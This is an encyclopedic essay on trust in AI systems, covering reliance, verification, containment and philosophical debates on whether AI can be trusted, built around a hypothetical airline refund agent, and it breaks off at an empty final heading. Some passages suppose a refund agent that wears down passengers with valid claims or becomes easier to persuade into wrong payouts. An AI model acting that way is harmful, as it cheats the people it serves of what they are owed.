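# Trust in AI systems: reliance, verification and containment

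## Four ways of depending on an AI system

Trust in AI systems is a subject in philosophy, computer security and public policy. It concerns how people should depend on software that is useful but sometimes wrong. People commonly use the word "trust" for nearly all the ways of depending on such software, but there are at least four. Relying on a system means acting on the assumption that it will work. Trusting it means relying on it and, on most philosophical accounts, also extending to it something like what people extend to a friend or a doctor. Verifying means checking the system's work. Containing it means limiting the damage a failure can do, even if nobody notices the failure.

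### Language models, agents and a refund desk

Many AI systems run on language models, which produce text a piece at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can get different answers. Operators can set a parameter called the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token, but answers still vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from an AI company, traces this variation to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition can change the total. In the article's example, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave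 102 different totals, though the true sum is zero. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition, so one user's answer can depend on how many others are online. Engineers can make the answers repeatable by removing this effect, but the system then runs more slowly and the answers can still be wrong.

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so its output can trigger an action such as searching a database or sending a payment. The software feeds the result of each action back to the model, which generates the next step. If an agent misreads a fare rule, it may spend money, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) asks, "A personal agent buys a plane ticket: will it drain your savings?" Craig Stoltz reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*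 (2026) that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers.

Airlines are also using AI themselves. CAPA's *AI*, an aviation industry analysis, describes carriers moving from demonstrations to agents that act in booking, retailing and the handling of disrupted journeys. Delta's AI assistant raised customer satisfaction scores by 25 points during travel disruptions, according to PYMNTS's *Delta AI Assistant Boosts Customer Satisfaction Scores 25 Points During Travel Disruptions* (2026). Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether such a system is correct, because a customer who receives a refund the airline did not owe will probably be very satisfied.

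Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to decide its refund requests. The agent handles 10,000 requests a month and pays $150 on average. It wrongly pays 2% of requests, and the airline loses the full amount each time. Having a person check the agent's decisions costs $4 per request and catches 90% of the wrong payments. These figures are illustrative and leave out customers whose valid claims the agent rejects.

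### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is the least demanding of these ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* uses the philosopher Richard Holton's definition, in which relying on something happening means planning on the supposition that it will. This doesn't require certainty, and people rely on an alarm clock even when they have doubts about the battery. The airline relies on its agent once it moves the refund staff to other jobs and budgets on the supposition that the agent will get most requests right, and it can do this while knowing about the 2%.

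According to the Stanford entry, trusting someone involves accepting vulnerability to them and relying on their competence and willingness to do what they are trusted to do. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase, and *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a paper on what honesty could mean for AI systems, still describes that view as widely accepted. Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is. Two candidates are goodwill toward the truster and a commitment to do what one is trusted to do, and each has its critics.

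The difference between trust and reliance is clearest when they fail, because only trust can be betrayed. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier recalls Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his regular habits. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had only counted on his routine. Baier also writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust", and describes shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. They may have to keep buying there, now counting on the security guards to frighten poisoners off.

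Suppose a passenger tells the AI refund agent about a death in the family and, without looking up the rules, accepts its answer that the fare is refundable. If the answer is false, the passenger may well feel let down as well as lose money. Philosophers disagree about whether it is appropriate to feel let down by software.

Economists tend to draw the line elsewhere. Partha Dasgupta (2002), in *Social Capital and Economic Performance*, builds on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who reserved "confidence" for expectations about whether an institution is able to do its job. Dasgupta uses "trust" for cases where there is reason to worry about someone's disposition, motives or incentives. Residents lack confidence in a police force with too few officers to patrol, and lack trust in one whose officers are corrupt. By this distinction, the refund agent's 2% seems to be a matter of confidence, unless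 the agent has something that deserves to be called a motive.

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. The two often don't match, as when clients trust a swindler or doubt an honest mechanic. At the airline, the agent's error rate doesn't depend on how the managers feel about it. In a 1988 passage quoted in Dominic Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, Dasgupta added that trustworthiness describes a person's overall disposition, but anyone deciding whether to trust that person at a given moment also needs to know the circumstances, since even a trustworthy person will break faith under the wrong incentives. Circumstances matter for machines too, though for reasons other than incentives. An agent with a fine record on ordinary refunds may be a bad one to depend on in a week when a storm cancels half the flights and the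 requests no longer resemble last month's.

Policy documents use the word even more broadly. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems that change after release, distinguishes reliability from trustworthiness. A system is reliable if it continues to perform as intended, while trustworthiness in the European policy tradition also includes transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight. The paper cites an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". Readers from philosophy will find this definition odd, because it makes checking part of what is supposed to earn trust.

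### Verification and containment

Verification establishes that an output, or a whole system, meets a stated requirement, using a check that does not rely on the system's own claims. At the refund desk, a clerk verifies the agent's decision by opening the booking, reading the fare rules and comparing them with the decision. Asking the agent whether it is sure is not verification, because the answer comes from the same source as the decision.

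The most rigorous kind of verification is mathematical proof, in which engineers write down the properties a program must have and prove, often with automated tools, that it has them. *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out two limits. Anyone who did not produce the proof still has to trust that it is correct. Also, a verified program usually runs inside a larger process, where a human mistake or a broken device can produce the wrong result even though the software did what the proof guaranteed. For example, the refund software might provably never pay the same claim twice and still pay the wrong person because an employee entered the wrong account number.

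Containment means assuming that some failures will get through and limiting what the system can reach or do, so that those failures cause bounded harm. Airport screening is a form of verification, and an aircraft's reinforced cockpit door is a form of containment in case the screening misses somebody. The airline could contain its refund agent by giving it an account that holds only a day's refund money and blocking its access to the records of passengers who have not made a request.

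*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study of how practitioners make AI dependable, found organisations that work this way. They treat the model as fundamentally untrusted and trust the architecture around it instead. They isolate the model, mask personal data before it reaches the model, and keep the AI components separate from the conventional software at the core of the system. One respondent, whose systems process the personal data of millions of citizens, required no trust in the model at all. The study also counts as containment the use of a separate "guardian" component to monitor another component's output. This is at least partly verification, so the two categories overlap in practice. Containment is expensive because it requires duplicate models, extra infrastructure and segregated data, and organisations with weaker requirements use less of it.

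### Why checking looks like the opposite of trust

Baier's first approximation to a definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Much of this vulnerability comes from the discretion given to the trusted person. A householder who does not know how to fix a leak lets the plumber decide what to do, and the plumber can use that freedom to do bad work and disguise it. Baier thinks this risk is inseparable from the benefit, because the same freedom lets the plumber deal with any problem found behind the wall.

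Dasgupta reaches a similar view from economics. He defines trust as a person's expectations about others' actions when she must choose her own before she can observe theirs. Even if the others have already acted, she may never be able to find out what they did, as when she must act on someone's assurance that a job is done.

The standard philosophical view is that observation displaces trust, as one would expect if trust exists where observation is missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a truster can reduce her risk by monitoring or constraining the other party, but past some threshold, the more she does of either, the less she trusts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a person who trusts a colleague to drive straight home after work, then secretly follows the colleague's car all the way there. By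 the end of the journey, the person no longer seems to be trusting the colleague. A negligible amount of monitoring is presumably compatible with trust, though philosophers have found it hard to specify how much is too much.

If we consider the refund agent instead of the driver, verification and containment start to look like substitutes for trust. An airline that pays a clerk $4 to check each request has stopped trusting the agent with refunds and now depends on the clerk. An airline that blocks large payments has taken away some of the agent's discretion. Some economists model delegation this way, treating monitoring as a costly alternative to trusting an employee. On this view, much of what companies and governments do in the name of trust in AI, such as keeping logs or requiring a human signature, works by making trust unnecessary.

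Insurance is the clearest exception to this opposition. A parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance limits the damage from a crash without restricting the teenager, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the purchase as compatible with trust. Trying to prevent the betrayal does undermine trust, as when the parent follows in another car. Containment can be of either kind. The airline leaves the agent's discretion intact if it sets money aside each month to cover bad refunds, but reduces it if it caps payments.

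Baier and Dasgupta also disagree about whether the threat of punishment replaces trust or supports it. Baier thinks shoppers who count on a poisoner's fear of the guards are relying on him but no longer trust him. Dasgupta thinks people would rarely make agreements without a credible penalty for breaking them, and that to trust one another generally they need confidence in whoever enforces the penalty. Dasgupta's view seems to fit commerce between strangers better, while Baier's seems to better describe what people mind losing when a friend starts asking for receipts.

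The conflict between trust and checking also eases over time. After a year of checking refunds, the airline has a record of how often the agent makes mistakes and on what kinds of request, and managers may use it to decide which checks to drop. This also makes the ISO definition less odd than it first appears. Checking replaces trust, which is an attitude, but the definition describes trustworthiness, a property that a system still has when it is inspected and that people often can't discover any other way.

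### What security engineers mean by "trusted"

Computer security uses the vocabulary of trust in a sense almost opposite to the everyday one. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020) adopts the definitions of the US National Security Agency (NSA). A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, the short statement of what the system must protect and how. A trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson gives the example of an NSA employee seen in an airport toilet selling cryptographic keys to a foreign diplomat. If nobody authorised the sale, the employee is "trusted but not trustworthy".

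In this sense, calling a component "trusted" means that the system is exposed to its failures, whatever anyone thinks of it. If the refund agent can send money with no check and no limit, it is a trusted component, even if every manager at the airline distrusts it. Philosophers mostly write about trust as something valuable that people can lose, whereas security engineers want as little of it as possible. They try to keep the trusted computing base small, meaning the set of parts that a system has to trust.

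The two traditions agree that a check reduces the trust placed in whatever it checks. The engineer's usage makes it easier to see that the dependence shifts to the check itself. Once a clerk must approve each refund, a mistake by the agent costs the airline money only if the clerk also misses it, so the clerk has become a trusted component. If the airline imposes a spending cap instead, it must trust the software that enforces the cap.

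Anderson also warns that people mean different things by "system". Vendors tend to mean the product, while a business usually has to consider its staff and customers as well. Anderson has seen many systems that were certified as secure break because someone used the equipment in a way the designers had not anticipated. A vendor who calls the refund system trustworthy may mean the language model, but the airline needs to know about the whole desk, including the clerk who has already approved three hundred refunds that day and is no longer reading the fare rules.

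## Why many philosophers say AI systems cannot be trusted

In the security engineer's sense, an airline trusts its refund agent as soon as the agent can pay out money unchecked. Philosophers who deny that anyone can trust an AI system use "trust" to mean reliance plus some extra factor. They accept that people rely on such systems, often sensibly, but deny that the systems can supply that factor. Their case depends heavily on what the factor is, and the main accounts of it are quite different.

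### Five accounts of the extra factor

Baier holds that the extra factor is goodwill. A patient who trusts a doctor relies on the doctor to act out of care for the patient, not just out of habit or fear of a lawsuit. Baier thinks this reliance makes betrayal possible. The refund agent would meet her condition only if it cared about the passenger, or at least about what the passenger cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. People trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well, and a con artist can rely on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Stretching "goodwill" to cover conscientiousness and other decent motives helps with the first objection, but the philosopher Karen Jones, who once held a version of the goodwill view, came to think that this makes the word a "meaningless catchall".

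Russell Hardin bases trust on self-interest instead. A customer trusts a mechanic if she believes that he wants to keep her as a customer and therefore treats her interests as part of his own, which Hardin calls encapsulating them. Hardin would not trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one designed to find out what he needed and work towards it, though he might rely on it heavily (quoted in Hatherley 2020, *Limits of trust in medical AI*). The refund agent presumably has no interest in keeping the passenger as a customer, but the airline does. The usual counterexample to Hardin's account is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He seems to fit Hardin's definition, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

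For Richard Holton, to trust someone is to rely on them from the "participant stance", which means treating them as a person who is responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Philosophers call feelings such as betrayal, resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes. Holton's account sets no direct requirements for the machine, so a bereaved passenger who feels betrayed by the refund agent might already fit it. Critics think Holton says too little about whether such a feeling is appropriate. Katherine Hawley adds that people can rely on someone from this stance without trusting them. Her partner might rely on her to cook every night and see her as a responsible person, but not trust her to cook, because she has never committed to doing it.

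Hawley concludes that to trust someone to do something, rather than merely rely on them, is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of someone who counts on a companion to bring lunch. This is mere reliance until the two regularly eat together and discuss the next day's plans, after which it is reasonable to expect an apology if no lunch arrives. Commitments can be unspoken or come with a job, and a trustworthy person only has to act in line with them, "regardless of motive". They don't even need to know that anyone is relying on them. Andrew Kirton objects with the case of an enlisted sailor, struggling in the water after a shipwreck, who trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first. The rescuers followed their duty, and the sailor felt betrayed. On Hawley's account, the refund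 agent wouldn't need feelings to be trusted, but it would need to be capable of having a commitment.

In her early work, Jones required a trusted person to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her". Her later account drops the requirement of goodwill. A trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a compelling reason to do what that person needs. Their ultimate motive may be love or duty, but not indifference or ill will. They must therefore know that someone is counting on them, whereas Baier thought people constantly trust others who don't notice it. On Jones's later account, a trustworthy AI system would have to recognize a user's dependence and give it weight as a reason.

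### The sceptical argument

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" and present the argument against using it so that they can respond. The argument, slightly expanded here, is as follows.

1. Trusting something means relying on it and also expecting an extra factor from it.
2. Only something that has motives, or that can owe a duty and deserve blame, can supply the extra factor.
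3. AI systems have no motives, owe no duties and deserve no blame.
4. Therefore people can rely on AI systems, but anyone who trusts one is making a mistake.

Hatherley illustrates the difference between reliance and trust with a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month and relies on her to do so again. It would be odd to say that the burglar trusts her. A patient in chronic pain who goes back to the same family doctor after 15 years does trust the doctor. Hatherley argues that AI systems have no motivation, and that if one misdiagnosed a patient who then died, people would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital rather than the system. Trusting an AI system would therefore be like trusting the sun to rise. This worries Hatherley because doctors will have to defer to systems that outperform them, and patients will then depend on systems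 they can't trust instead of on their doctors.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) divides trust between people into five parts: the truster has confidence in the other party, believes them competent, is vulnerable to them, may feel betrayed by them, and has some view of their motive. Ryan thinks the first three can apply to AI. Some theorists hold that trust is just a prediction that the other party will perform. This "rational" account does fit AI, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance rather than trust. Ryan cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that competent people with the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is but may still differ over whether to trust that person. People also sign peace treaties with those who have broken their word before, which would make little sense if trust depended only on past performance.

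The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the 52-member expert group behind the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, gives the bluntest version of this objection in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). He called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. As Zanotti and colleagues point out, the objection is that the whole vocabulary is misapplied, as if someone had ascribed colours to numbers. On this view, calling the refund agent untrustworthy is as much a mistake as calling it trustworthy. The airline therefore learns nothing about its own agent from the objection, which would still apply if the error rate fell from 2% to zero.

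### Whether trust needs anything beyond reliance

People already talk about trusting objects. They trust Google Maps to find the fastest route and wonder whether to trust a phone battery during a run (Viehoff 2023). Most people also seem untroubled when researchers ask them to judge the trustworthiness of AI agents. Sceptics can reply that such talk is figurative. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) accept that drivers call a car trustworthy but think it would be inappropriate to demand an apology from the car.

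Ordinary usage probably can't settle whether trust differs from reliance. Zanotti and colleagues observe that people use the two words almost interchangeably, happily saying that they trust their scales and rely on their cardiologist. The sceptics' premise is more defensible as a claim about two relationships than about a word. A patient relates to a doctor differently from how a burglar relates to a homeowner, and someone who calls both relationships trust can still accept everything Hatherley says about the difference. Some philosophers have taken this approach and built accounts of trust that don't need the extra factor, or need a different one.

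### Motives, duties and blame

On Baier's and Hardin's accounts, AI can't be trusted because it has no motives. Hawley's and Margaret Urban Walker's accounts don't depend on motive. For Walker, trusting people means expecting them to act as they should, and a trustworthy person may do so out of pride in the job or fear of a penalty. The lack of motives therefore can't by itself support Hatherley's claim that AI is not an appropriate object of trust on any familiar philosophical account. Mainz (2023) replies in *Medical AI* that at least one account of trust between agents does apply to medical AI.

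Sceptics who accept Hawley's account have to argue that AI systems can't have commitments. This is hard because Hawley allows a role to confer a commitment, and the refund agent has a role. A vending machine has a role too, but a refund clerk seems to differ from it in being able to answer for a broken commitment, by explaining, apologising and making amends. The agent can produce the text of an apology, but it has nothing of its own to make amends with, and the passenger would get the money back from the airline. It seems more natural to say that the airline made the commitment and uses the agent to keep it.

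It is less clear that trust requires someone to blame. Ryan groups a dog that tears up the couch with lifts and computers, as things that can disappoint people but not betray them. Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, agrees with Ryan about AI but thinks people can trust dogs, because a dog can respond to its owner's trust. If Al is right about dogs, people can properly trust something that is not a full moral agent, and the sceptics need a different reason for excluding AI.

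Ryan also uses the philosopher Herman Tavani's story of a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. The robot refuses to run a red light although Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot's software left it no freedom to do otherwise. Ryan concludes that only full moral agents can betray. But the appeal to freedom is risky for the sceptic, because many philosophers think that physical causes determine human actions too, and still hold people responsible for them.

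### Whether the word does harm

Ryan also objects to the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it humanises machines, by suggesting that they have feelings towards their users, and because it diverts responsibility from the people who build and deploy them. On responsibility, Ryan is answering Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that every company has a duty to ensure that its products don't cause harm, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made the decision. Ryan prefers the term "reliable AI" and would keep "trustworthy" for organisations. An eBay user, for example, relies on the site's algorithms and trusts the company.

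These claims are about the effects of using a word, so conceptual analysis can't establish them. Ryan gives reasons to expect that talk of trustworthy AI will mislead users and help companies avoid blame, but does not measure either effect. Trusting a machine also need not mean excusing its owner. An airline that trusts a human clerk normally still has to answer to passengers for the clerk's mistakes, and the same could be true when it trusts a machine.

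The worry is more convincing where a company gains from the confusion. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints a passage in which Metzinger calls the trustworthy AI narrative a way of developing future markets. He adds that good, robust AI would only make an untrustworthy corporation more effective at behaving unethically. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whose work Ryan draws on, writes that experienced builders of AI agents are horrified to see ordinary users hand over their passwords and credit cards to systems that nobody has checked. That harm comes from the lack of checking, and it would be just as bad if the users called what they were doing reliance.

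### The minimal-agency reply

In *Intentional machines*, Starke, Brule and colleagues challenge the premise that AI systems have nothing like motives. They defend trust in medical AI by attributing a minimal form of agency to it. Durán and Pozzi explain that this agency comes from the way designers make AI systems adapt to and influence the social settings they work in, and doesn't involve beliefs or desires. The argument is modelled on the Berlin key, an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The lock is designed so that nobody can take the key out without locking the door. Because the key helps get people to lock up, Starke and colleagues count it as an agent in a weak sense. They think that if a key qualifies, it isn't far-fetched to say that an AI system does too.

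They then split trust in AI into three questions: whether the system avoids malfunctions (reliability), whether its predictions are accurate (competence), and what it is for (intentions). People have less reason to trust a system's intentions if it discriminates, and more if they can interpret how it works. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* restates the model with "intentions" in quotation marks, and explains that developers put them into the system.

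The Berlin key shows that an object can carry out somebody's purpose, but the purpose belongs to whoever wanted the door locked. If the key's kind of agency were enough for trust, people could trust keys and lifts, not just doctors, and the distinction the extra factor was meant to explain would disappear. Starke and colleagues also make a weaker claim, quoted in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, that trust in AI may be indirect trust in the people who develop and regulate it. Sceptics can accept this, since Ryan already allows trust in those people.

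The question about intentions is still worth asking, because an accuracy score can miss their effects. For example, an airline's refund agent could apply the fare rules accurately but, because the airline wanted it to, ask so many follow-up questions that passengers with valid claims give up.

A simpler problem with the premise is that it may go out of date. Zanotti and colleagues limit their discussion to current AI systems, and accept that future ones with intentions, consciousness and free will would arguably qualify as trustworthy or untrustworthy. Ryan limits the argument to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Language models don't fit that description well, since the model that decides refunds can also write software or console the bereaved. The sceptics therefore need to make their case again for these systems, although being able to do many things is not the same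 as having motives.

### What trust is for

Pepijn Al's *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) starts from what trust does for people and relies less on what goes on inside a machine. Trusting someone tells them "I'm counting on you", which gives a trustworthy person an extra, though not always decisive, reason to do what they are trusted to do. A friend who knows they are trusted with a secret is more likely to keep it. Trust therefore reduces the risk of depending on others. The same standard applies to institutions, so a hospital whose staff are indifferent to their patients' trust is not trustworthy, even if it delivers perfect care.

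Trusting a machine doesn't change how it behaves. A driver's trust doesn't make a car less likely to break down, and YouTube's algorithm won't recommend better videos to viewers who trust it. Blame doesn't work either, because getting angry with Google Maps won't change the next route. Pepijn Al concludes that people should direct their trust and blame at developers and at the organisations using AI, whose behaviour they can affect.

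This is probably the best sceptical argument. It explains why people would want a notion of trust in addition to reliance, and it allows for trust in dogs and hospitals without any theory of consciousness. People can also check its claim about behaviour.

### Models that respond to being counted on

It is no longer obvious that an AI system cannot respond to being trusted. A car has no input that could register its driver's trust, but a language model's output depends on the text it receives. If a passenger writes "I'm counting on you" to a refund agent that runs on a language model, those words can change what the agent does. This works only if the passenger expresses the trust, but Jones's later account also requires the trusted person to know about it.

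Telling the agent that a passenger is counting on it might change its decisions, but not in the way that trust calls for. Suppose the airline runs 1,000 old refund requests through the agent twice, the second time adding a sentence that says the passenger is counting on it. If the agent then approves more invalid claims as well as more valid ones, the sentence has only made it easier to persuade, and dishonest passengers will soon learn to include it. A good clerk who took the sentence as a reason would read the fare rules more carefully and make fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong refusals, which would mean refusing some people who were counting on approval. If the agent did the same, its behaviour would meet Jones's condition, at least for refunds. The airline would also want to check whether the agent still did this when passengers used unusual words to say they were counting on it.

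Two studies test abilities related to trust in language models. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) found that models' internal activations differ between texts that seem trustworthy and texts that don't, and that the signal is most strongly associated with fairness, certainty and accountability. But a model could detect these cues perfectly and still act no differently when someone depends on it. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models can reason about trust between two people, and whether a model playing one of them can plan actions that instil trust in the other. Success at planning such actions would be poor evidence of good motives, since people who intend to cheat others can also be good at gaining their trust.

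Philosophers also disagree about whether behaviour could ever be enough for trust. For Hawley it is enough once a commitment exists, but no test of the agent's decisions can show that the commitment belongs to the agent rather than the airline. Hardin's automaton serves its user's interests and still doesn't qualify. Ryan grants that engineers might program a machine to have motivational states and replicate emotional reactions, but objects that it would feel nothing, so nothing would matter to it. Ryan calls such reactions "pre-defined", which describes a trained model poorly, since nobody writes its answers in advance. But the objection is about feeling, so it would apply however the answers were produced. On this view, whether people can trust AI depends on whether AI can be conscious, which nobody knows how to settle.

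Jones's later condition is harder to apply. Treating someone's dependence as a compelling reason could just mean reliably doing what such a reason calls for, and a model might do that. Or it could require understanding the reason and acting because of it. One argument for the first reading is that people never observe each other's reasons directly and have to judge them from conduct. But the same conduct is weaker evidence in a model, because its training text contains a vast number of examples of people responding to someone who needs them. The model would therefore tend to produce the language of concern whether or not it had any.

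This may not matter much to the passenger. If the agent made fewer mistakes for people who said they were counting on it, those people would get the benefit that Pepijn Al thinks trust exists to provide. But the airline would have to ask why the agent was less careful with everyone else.

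## Accounts of trust that can apply to AI systems

Sceptics hold that trust requires motives, commitments or something else that AI systems lack. Other philosophers want a notion of trust that applies to machines. Some of them try to distinguish trust from mere reliance by the truster's habits of mind, and others by the machine's purpose. These accounts disagree about whom or what a passenger trusts when she accepts a refund agent's answer, and about what would make that trust a mistake.

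### Reliance without monitoring

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò distinguish trust from reliance by whether the person keeps assessing the system. Under their definition of "simple trust", quoted in Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023), a person simply trusts a system to do something if she is willing to rely on it for that purpose and plans to do so without gathering or considering any more information about whether it is capable.

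Suppose the airline's refund manager reads every decision during the agent's first three months. She is relying on it while still forming a view of how well it works. Once she has seen enough, she stops reading and doesn't plan to look again. She now has simple trust in the agent. Simple trust describes only the manager's attitude, so she could extend it to a system that doesn't deserve it. If she also considers the agent trustworthy, she has what Ferrario and colleagues call paradigmatic trust. They think most writing on trustworthy AI is about this fuller form.

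Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should need constant monitoring. People rely on lifts for years without checking anything, and it isn't obvious that their relationship to the lifts changed in that time. The definition also has the odd result that Kant's neighbours would come to trust him as soon as they stopped monitoring his habits, whatever they thought of him. Similarly, reading every decision costs the airline $40,000 a month at $4 a request, so the manager might stop only because someone cut her budget. She would think no better of the agent than before, but by the definition she would now trust it.

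A later version of the account, centred on reliance, mostly avoids this objection by treating trust as a property that reliance has to a greater or lesser degree, rather than as something added to reliance. The less time and money people spend checking a system while they use it, the more they trust it, so an airline that reads one in ten of its agent's decisions trusts the agent more than an airline that reads them all. Whether people should trust a system that much is a separate question, and the manager with no budget trusts the agent a great deal but may have no good reason to. Under the later version, people are also expected to rely on a system appropriately, efficiently and for objective reasons.

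This definition is clear, and an airline could estimate how much it trusts its machines from what it pays people to check them. But sceptics never denied that people rely on machines with more or less checking, so they would probably object only to calling this "trust".

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that to trust a thing to do its job is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will. The truster tends to accept immediately that the thing will work, and also tends to deflect questions about whether she should accept this. Nguyen models this on Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person intends to do something and also intends not to let herself be talked out of it. Trust of this kind can survive an occasional doubt, and minor evidence won't usually make the truster reconsider.

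A novice climber halfway up a wall depends on the rope for her life. She may know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use and still be unable to stop worrying about hers. Nguyen would say that she relies on the rope but doesn't yet trust it. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has beginners jump off just above their last anchor point until falling bores them, then repeat the exercise from a little higher. Eventually they can think about the climb instead of the rope. Nguyen lost this kind of trust in other drivers after one swerved across a country road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but could no longer take them for granted.

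The attitude concerns particular cases, so it differs from a general absence of monitoring. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who doubts human memory in her work but still trusts her own, because she never questions her recollection of breakfast. Similarly, if an airline audited its refund agent every month but the staff at the desk acted on each decision without questioning it, the staff would trust the agent in Nguyen's sense.

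Nguyen argues that people do feel betrayed by things with no goodwill and no commitments, such as a failing memory or shaking hands, because they had built these things into the way they think and act. This is a reply to the objection that a rope can't be trusted because it can't betray anyone. Tools can become part of a person in a similar way, so a car whose steering suddenly fails provokes a sharper reaction than the annoyance of a collapsed bookshelf. People can also break commitments without anyone feeling betrayed, as when a distant official mishandles a visa application.

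Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside the forms people have in each other, and doesn't claim that ropes deserve moral criticism. A sceptic could therefore accept nearly all of this account, adding only that a passenger who feels let down by the refund agent still has nobody to resent except the people behind it.

Nguyen's account is more useful as a warning. Someone who trusts a source in this way gives it what Nguyen calls a direct pipeline into her thinking, so its errors get in as easily as its correct answers. If a company changes how its search engine ranks results, it also changes what its users pay attention to, and they may never notice. Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they trust every new device or service this way without considering the risk.

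*Caveat Usor*, a paper that applies Nguyen's account to AI, recommends combining trust with vigilance. A vigilant user is ready to suspend the unquestioning attitude when she notices signs of malfunction, but she doesn't look for them, because actively searching would be incompatible with trust. This protects her only from failures that produce noticeable signs. If the refund agent misreads a fare rule but explains its answer fluently, the passenger sees no sign that anything is wrong.

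### Obligations that come from a function

People can firmly trust someone or something that doesn't deserve it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) therefore starts from the trusted party rather than the attitude of the person trusting. It defines trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, with a stronger disposition making a party more trustworthy. Context determines how strong the disposition must be and which obligations matter. For example, a doctor's patients and a hospital's stakeholders may care about different parts of the doctor's work. On this account, an AI system's obligations come from its function, so it can be trustworthy without goodwill or good character.

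Simion and Kelp distinguish design functions, which come from what the designers intended, from etiological functions, which come from a history of success. Pumping blood is an etiological function of hearts because it benefited earlier animals, which helps explain why hearts still exist. A knife normally has both kinds of function, since its designer meant it to cut and people keep making knives because they cut well.

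When the two kinds of function conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one. They imagine a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as its designers planned, but systems of this type exist because they find tumours, so it fails an obligation and is less trustworthy than a normal one. Hawley's commitment account has trouble explaining why the faulty system is less trustworthy if an AI system's commitments come from its design, because the system meets all of them. Hawley also allows people to be trustworthy by avoiding commitments they might not meet. This makes sense for a busy friend, but a self-driving car that never undertook to drive anyone would not count as trustworthy for that reason.

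Simion and Kelp complain that the lists of requirements in policy documents don't explain why each item belongs there. On their account, an item belongs if the system needs it to fulfil its function-based obligations. A credit-scoring system plausibly has to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may not have to explain as much to patients, since most of them couldn't follow the explanation.

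*Honesty and Its Limits* questions whether a tool can have obligations of the kind that would ground trustworthiness. Simion and Kelp could reply that a heart can malfunction, so there is a way it is supposed to work, and nobody thinks this requires the heart to be blameworthy. This reply gives a system a standard to meet, but "obligation" then means much less than it does when a doctor has an obligation to a patient.

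Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that Simion and Kelp's account handles cancer diagnosis elegantly, because the system's function there is to represent something correctly. He doubts that the account extends easily to systems with other kinds of function. A related difficulty is that new kinds of system have no history of success, so their obligations can come only from their designers, which brings back the problem of bad design.

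A more serious problem is that a system's function may work against the person relying on it. Suppose airlines keep buying refund agents that wear passengers down with follow-up questions, because those agents save money. Saving money this way would then help explain why such agents exist, and an agent that did it consistently would be meeting its obligations, even though passengers would be foolish to trust it. Simion and Kelp might answer that the agent is trustworthy for the airline and untrustworthy for passengers, since context determines which obligations count. But that answer requires the agent to have obligations to passengers already, and it isn't clear that this history gives it any. It may be better to derive the obligations from the system's social role, so that a refund agent owes passengers what a refund clerk would owe them.

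### Giving a system discretion

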